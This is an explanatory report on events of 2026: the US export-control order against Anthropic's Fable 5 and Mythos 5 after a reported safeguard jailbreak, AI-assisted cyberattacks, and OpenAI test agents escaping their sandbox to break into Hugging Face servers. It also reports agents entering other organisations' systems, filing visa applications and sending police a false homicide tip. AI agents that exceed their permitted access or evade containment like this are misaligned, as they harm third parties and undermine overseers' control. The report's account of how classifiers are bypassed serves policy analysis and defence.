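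Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which did not name them. A Politico source quoted by Nolan said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Jassy's report may have been less accidental than it first appeared.

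At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. The company argued instead of complying. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. The software developer Simon Willison logged his first failed request at 9:59 p.m. (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

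Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday, but the talks had ended without an agreement by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

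### Two accounts of the dispute

On 13 June David Sacks, who still advised the president as co-chair of his science and technology council, posted an account of the dispute on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised his post. Officials and people close to Anthropic gave reporters further details.

| Question | Sacks and White House officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
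|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It gave access to a cyberweapon, so it was serious | It was narrow and revealed minor flaws that weaker models could find |
| What happened before the order? | Officials spent hours asking Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat |
| Was the order justified? | It was a last resort, issued reluctantly | It was disproportionate, and the same standard would halt all new models |
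| Was Anthropic being consistent? | It had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, then put a consumer product ahead of safety | It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process |

In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal and Amodei declined, but the accounts differ on how much warning he had. An official told Axios that the conversations began early on Friday, while Anthropic's source said the first call came at 1 p.m. A source close to the company also said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

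Sacks had some basis for his remark about regulation. On 10 June Amodei published an essay that called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also proposed reversing the release of models that failed outside tests, and two days later the government forced his company to withdraw Claude Fable 5. But Amodei had proposed tests by qualified third parties under rules for frontier developers generally, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to one company and gave no specific details of his security concern.

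### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could reproduce Amazon's exploit demonstration. They included GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The report also says that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. If these results are right, the bypass gave users no added capability over other public models.

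The comparison shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5, but it does not show what a more ambitious user could have got with the same method. If the method also worked for difficult attacks, it could have given users access to the abilities that make Mythos unusual.

Anthropic's classifiers block three kinds of request: plainly harmful ones, such as asking for a chain of exploits; ambiguous ones, such as asking for a search for flaws; and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. A minor jailbreak gets past the block on the safety margin, and sometimes the block on ambiguous requests, but not the block on plainly harmful ones. Anthropic replied that Amazon's method was a minor jailbreak and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The exploit demonstration fits that description less well than the search for flaws does. Anthropic's statement on 12 June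 described the flaws but did not mention the demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of their conclusion; if accurate, it would be awkward for Commerce. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which makes such claims hard to check.

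On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 100 signatories (SC Media, 2026), including employees of Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom (Defense One, 2026). The signatories wrote that Amazon's method had only made it possible to check code for security flaws, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They called Anthropic's models "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and said that Chinese models were only months behind. In their view, the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

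The letter supported Anthropic by arguing that its model was not uniquely good, although Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at both finding and exploiting flaws. The letter's claim is easier to defend for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because Epoch AI had measured a large lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5 in exploitation. But Amazon's researchers had not used that advantage, so the signatories could be right about the bypass even if they were wrong about the model in general.

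The evidence made public so far suggests that the bypass was minor. Officials had to act before most of that evidence was available, and a trusted company had just alarmed them. However, they could have checked whether other models did the same thing. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 did, so the check evidently did not take long. Officials would also have needed to find out how far the method could go, which is harder to do in a day.

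### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

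The second power is a poor fit for what Lutnick did, because he restricted foreign nationals from every country, including allies. The law firm thought the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using this rule to require a worldwide licence. Harvard Law Review noted that the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

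Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had published advisory opinions that customers' remote use of software is not an export, and all three were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think Commerce lacks that power now.

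The best argument for Commerce is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign user could in effect obtain part of the technology this way. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models, so the government could use another of the company's warnings against it in court. Harvard Law Review replies that under the export rules, giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of distillation should count for more.

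On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican Members of Congress (2026) sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether any other public model had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it classifies something as an emerging technology. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

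Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that private letters to companies do not necessarily go through the process used for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the rule on military intelligence, but it does not answer the question about the 2018 Act. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

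### Why the order covered Mythos 5 too

A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not obviously explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. The organisations that used Mythos 5 could already use its cyber abilities without a jailbreak. Officials may have restricted both versions of the same model as a precaution, but there is also evidence that they were worried about who had access to Mythos.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. It was unclear which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The suspicion is plausible, since unauthorised people had reached the restricted Mythos model in April with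 information from a data breach, but one anonymous source is weak evidence for it.

The government had also become unhappy with Anthropic's choice of partners. According to Washington Post reporting described by Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. If so, Kessler could be right that a phone call was not the basis for the order, although the call would still explain why the order came that Friday.

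The two models returned on different terms, which fits the idea that officials had two separate worries. Mythos 5 returned first, to American organisations the government had approved. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's method. After Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

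### Whether the two sides contradicted themselves

Anthropic's claims are compatible, because it thought the model was dangerous without safeguards and safe enough to release with them. But whether releasing Fable 5 was consistent with withholding Mythos depends on how well the safeguards work. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter pointed out that if people can easily bypass them, Fable 5 carries the risk that led Anthropic to keep Mythos from the public.

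Anthropic had made its position harder to defend by releasing Fable 5 a week after saying it knew of no developer with strong enough safeguards. It says it doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. With the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, it also spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the company predicts that somebody eventually will. It released the model anyway, arguing that finding one would take a lot of effort and that monitoring would quickly catch anyone who used it. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders largely have to take the company's word for how good the monitoring is.

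In April, Anthropic withheld a model because of what attackers might do with it. By that standard, it was irrelevant in June that the company had seen no harmful result. Its tests of the safeguards were a stronger defence.

In May, Sacks had opposed a voluntary review because it might turn into licensing, but in June he defended a compulsory licence. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government before release. This could explain the difference, since an administration can leave most AI alone and still make an exception for a few models with military value. But a rule that requires government approval for every model above a certain level is a licensing system, even if it is unwritten, and a person familiar with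 the matter described it to Axios in those terms.

The order also clashed with other policies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explained that the administration was promoting packages of American AI to its allies under a 2025 initiative. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depended. The order made Anthropic disable a model that British hospitals were piloting, according to the British MP Al Carns. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, found it baffling that officials would loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models.

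Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025, but he now treated its account of Mythos as a reason to act. He could say that the evidence had changed, since Mythos Preview did not become public until April. Or he may only have been holding Anthropic to its own standards. If so, his argument is at most evidence that the company was hypocritical, and the bypass could still be minor.

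### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and the company says the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore still relies on its other defences, including monitoring. The new classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

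The fix supports one of the government's complaints. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic fixed it within 18 days. It could hardly have trained a classifier in the 90 minutes it was given, but it could have suspended Fable 5 while it trained one. Suspending the model over a bypass Anthropic considered trivial, though, would have set a damaging precedent for every later complaint.

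On 30 June Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Early access. Officials can test models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Faster warnings. Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before it publishes them.
- Joint research. It will create dedicated teams and set aside computing power for government testing.
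- A common standard. It will work with officials and competitors on voluntary security and testing rules for all frontier developers.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The company had other reasons to settle the dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that it was preparing to go public and that investors would worry that the government could switch off its products.

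Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily users can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's own tests. A common scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model. But the companies writing it sell AI models or invest in their developers, so an independent body should probably have the final say.

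The new arrangement is formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in Trump's June executive order. Another developer had already agreed to a government request on 26 June to release its new models to a small group of trusted partners first. The order on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but it probably made such requests harder to refuse.

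### How much the warnings contributed

The order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and two days after Amodei's essay. The essay probably didn't cause the order if the National Security Agency was already asking for export controls before the release of Fable 5. The April announcement is a more likely cause, but the order came much sooner after Amazon's report.

Officials cited Anthropic's words more directly here than in any earlier case. Sacks used the company's lobbying to argue that it should have withdrawn Fable 5, and the official who spoke to Axios used Mythos as the threshold for government control. But Sacks wrote his post the day after the order, while publicly defending it. In his letter, Lutnick cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence as the legal grounds.

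Several other explanations are plausible. Amazon's report explains the order's timing, and the worries about partners and Chinese access help explain why it covered Mythos 5 and focused on foreigners. The role of the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic is harder to assess. Sacks denied that it played any part, while Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration had been cooperating with Anthropic on access to Mythos before June. It also lifted the export controls within weeks, even as it kept defending the supply-chain designation in court. Both facts count against revenge as the main motive, but the feud may have made officials less willing to believe Amodei when he called the bypass minor.

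Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the order and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agreed that Anthropic had encouraged controls on frontier models, but considered the order a serious escalation by the government. LeCun is probably right that the warnings mattered, because the Treasury secretary would not normally get on the phone about a report that a model had found some simple flaws.

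However, officials also had evidence from outside Anthropic that Mythos was dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own tests in April, and the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, which would have given the agency first-hand reasons to fear the model's spread. Anthropic's warning and the model's demonstrated capability would both have pushed officials in the same direction, and the public record does not show which influenced them more.

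The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 also doesn't show whether officials were responding to a model's capability or to its developer's warnings. GPT-5.5 had roughly matched the first version of Mythos Preview on the British institute's simulated network, and it could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. The Commerce Department left it on the market. Officials said this was because Mythos was more capable, and Epoch AI's results on exploits partly support that. But OpenAI had also never said publicly that GPT-5.5 was too dangerous to release.

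## Recorded harm from AI hacking and unauthorised agents

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because of a bypass that, as far as anyone has shown, had hurt nobody. Meanwhile, attackers were breaking into real organisations with the help of weaker AI models. A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company during a test, although nobody had told them to attack it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.)

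Capabilities, intrusions and losses should be counted separately. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown a capability. An intrusion is access to a real system without its owner's permission. It does some harm even if nothing is taken, because the owner has to investigate and make repairs. A loss is what the victim ends up without, such as money, private data or a working service. The companies mostly warned of enormous losses. One benchmark, from California's SB 53, is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

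### Attacks by people using AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

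Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the attackers used Claude to extract account details and other private data. Claude also gave the attackers credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. Anthropic did not name the victims, estimate the cost, or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could have used to check who was responsible.

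Anthropic described larger thefts in its September 2026 misuse report. One operator, whom Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and rebuilt any that had been detected.

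Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

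Anthropic is the main source for all of these cases. Microsoft's own report, published in July, partly confirms one of them by describing how the Russian operator attacked hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

It is also hard to say how much of the damage AI caused. Spies and extortionists stole data on a large scale before they had AI, so each theft can't be attributed entirely to it. Anthropic argues that AI makes attackers faster and lets them reach more victims. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That is fast, but a proper estimate of AI's effect would have to compare it with what the same people managed without AI.

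Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The attackers used its weaker models, so these thefts are not evidence for or against the April warning about Mythos Preview. They show that criminals could already do serious damage with models that no company had thought too dangerous to sell. The published cases are a small selection. For a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

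By the autumn, victims were reporting such attacks themselves. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, said on 30 October that an outsider had used "offensive agentic techniques" to enter its internal systems. The intruder reached customers' names and email addresses, but Chainalysis had no evidence of access to its investigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an AI agent that was trying to get its cloud credentials. Related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data, according to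 Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026).

David Kennedy, a former National Security Agency hacker, told CNN that AI agents had stolen a customer's data and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified this, and the company remains unnamed, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*.

### What the attacks have cost

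The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all online crime.

Little of this seems to be hacking. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI described scammers using AI to make fake profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). For comparison, the FBI centre, IC3, put losses from data breaches at $435 million, whether or not the attackers used AI.

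The FBI said its $893 million AI figure could be too low, and someone fooled by a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned. But scammers would have taken some of that money without AI. The total is close to California's billion-dollar threshold only because it combines thousands of crimes with an average loss of about $40,000. The figures end in 2025, so they exclude the 2026 incidents.

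One theft in 2026 was far above the threshold. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement. Security specialists interviewed the next day for The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said they saw no sign of AI in the attack.

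Binance gave a more complicated account on 3 November. The thieves had compromised an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, then used it and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026). Binance said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted and that it would bear the loss itself, as Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reported.

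The AI tool was one step in a plan that also needed a fake employer, malware and stolen credentials, and there is no public evidence that the theft would have failed without it, so it would be misleading to call this a $6.3 billion loss caused by AI. The attackers also hijacked the victim's own AI tool, which is a different problem from the one AI companies had mainly warned about, that AI would make attackers more capable. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) likewise presented AI-driven theft on this scale as still to come.

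### Agents acting without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents that were supposed to have no internet access. From 8 July some got online through a flaw in a software service that OpenAI ran for them, then looked for the answers to their test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was a likely source of those answers.

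According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the likely source on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

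This is the best-verified incident of its kind. Hugging Face and OpenAI both investigated, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis, which found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted.

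That restriction matters because the problem began earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. On 27 June, for example, a security alert led staff to agents that were misusing the software service, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had removed the safeguards, which explains much of what happened in July. It does not explain an episode in May, when an agent tried and failed to break through the same service to get online. OpenAI had given the agent a spreadsheet task that was impossible without internet access but had nothing to do with hacking.

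An OpenAI agent also got past the controls on an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. There was no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions two more cases from training or testing, in which agents reached a research organisation's private data and altered a third party's database.

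Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to The New Indian Express. ABC News pointed out that the models in these cases already had internet access, which their developers had given them deliberately or by mistake, so they did not have to escape first. The public depends on the developers for most details of these intrusions.

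In October, Anthropic also reported that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said its systems were not compromised, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Claude had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the police confirmed the incident. Neither case was an intrusion, since anyone can fill in a public form, but a false report of a killing can waste police time or send officers to an innocent person's home.

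Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. If that delay is typical, many incidents from October and November 2026 had still not been disclosed in December. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

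### How the damage compares with the warnings

None of these accounts attributes a death to an AI attack or an unauthorised agent, or reports a loss of $1 billion or more from an incident that AI clearly caused. The record could change as victims come forward, but a mass-casualty attack or a long failure of hospitals or power supplies would be hard to hide.

The number of people affected comes closer to Anthropic's estimate that a major attack could affect more than 100 million, because the airline intrusion alone exposed systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. But "affect" can cover both a leaked travel record and a cancelled operation, and the thefts are far less severe than the stated risk.

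The agent incidents come closer to confirming warnings about what AI can do than warnings of catastrophe. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in the spring, it could not say whether the model would succeed against a defended system. The agents did break into Hugging Face, a live company with a security team. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed that capabilities measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings". The main model involved was an unreleased research model, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available and was also involved.

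Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. This is possible, but the July agents attacked Hugging Face because it might have the test answers, and an agent would have a similar reason to enter a hospital's systems only if its task seemed to require something there. The Medicare case shows that an agent's task can lead it to a health agency. To harm patients, an agent would also have to change or disable something rather than only read it, but agents have already altered one outside database.

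Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether the forecast was right.

### What governments did after the incidents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). It sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October (date from PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*). The FTC wanted marketing material and documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, and it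 planned to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

A subpoena is still a demand for information, but a company can't decline it. The FTC also did not need a new law. Its likely basis, according to National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, is the long-standing ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company might have acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or deceptively by overstating how well its safeguards worked. State attorneys general have opened their own inquiries into rogue agents.

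The White House moved faster. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that coordinates AI policy, said that all AI companies must promptly disclose and fix such incidents, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą*, the Force called this a national security obligation and said it would not tolerate late reports. But it named no penalty or means of enforcement, so the demand is weaker than Biden's 2023 reporting rules, which relied on the Defense Production Act.

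The table lists these measures alongside the earlier federal ones. It shows the order of events but does not prove that one caused the next.

| What came first | Federal measure that followed | Time between them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Biden's executive order | 5 months | Compulsory reporting |
| Mythos Preview announcement, April 2026 | Trump's executive order | 8 weeks | Voluntary testing |
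| Amazon's report of a bypass, June 2026 | Export-control order | 1 day | Withdrawal of two models |
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, July 2026 | FTC subpoenas | 12 weeks | Compulsory disclosure by two companies |
| Anthropic's report of visa applications, October 2026 | White House reporting demand | 1 day | Described as compulsory, with no stated penalty |

The strongest government measure followed Amazon's report, which described no harm to anyone, rather than the more harmful Hugging Face intrusion. The government responded within a day to the visa applications, which did almost no damage, but the subpoenas came twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The government may react faster when its own systems are involved. In October it also had a new office whose job was to respond, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the reporting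 demand as that office's first "action".

Even so, the incidents seem to have moved the Trump administration further than warnings had. Trump's June order invited companies to cooperate, but by October his officials were telling them that reporting was mandatory. The warnings that AI executives issued in September, and the voluntary accord some of them signed at the White House, may also have contributed. But the link to the incidents is more direct, because the officials addressed Anthropic by name and demanded that it compensate those affected, whereas the two executive orders cited no company's warning.

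## The September 2026 calls to slow AI and the White House Accord

AI executives had warned of catastrophe for years while speeding up AI development. In September 2026, less than eight weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Later that month, President Trump and six companies signed an AI safety accord, but none of its terms slows AI development.

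### From an open letter to a resignation

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

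The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, not a slowdown that summer. OpenAI endorsed the letter on the same terms. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a company statement that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman sounded a little more worried. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he told a podcast "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

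The warnings became blunter on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He thought the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to ABC Color's *Director ejecutivo de Anthropic pide desaceleración inmediata* (2026). He wrote that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private (Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*).

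Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), said much the same thing under his own name that day. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026).

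Hubinger's forecast includes an event, a probability and a date, September 2036, so it is more complete than anything in the 2023 extinction statement. Like other low-probability forecasts, it is almost impossible to test by waiting. The probability is his personal judgement, not a measurement. It shows how worried a well-informed insider was and gives other researchers a specific figure to dispute.

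### Amodei's three steps

Four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, Amodei wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable.

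He did not think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023, when some researchers called for a pause. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

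- Embedded evaluators. Each company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
- Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law.
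- Coordination with authoritarian governments. The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with China and others, as far as each side can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first of these. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae observed that this lets others verify what Anthropic does without slowing it down, and that every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else.

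The criticism is fair, though a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to less careful competitors. But Scribner noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they had paused some development over safety concerns that summer and resumed after adding safeguards, so short pauses were evidently possible without anyone else's agreement.

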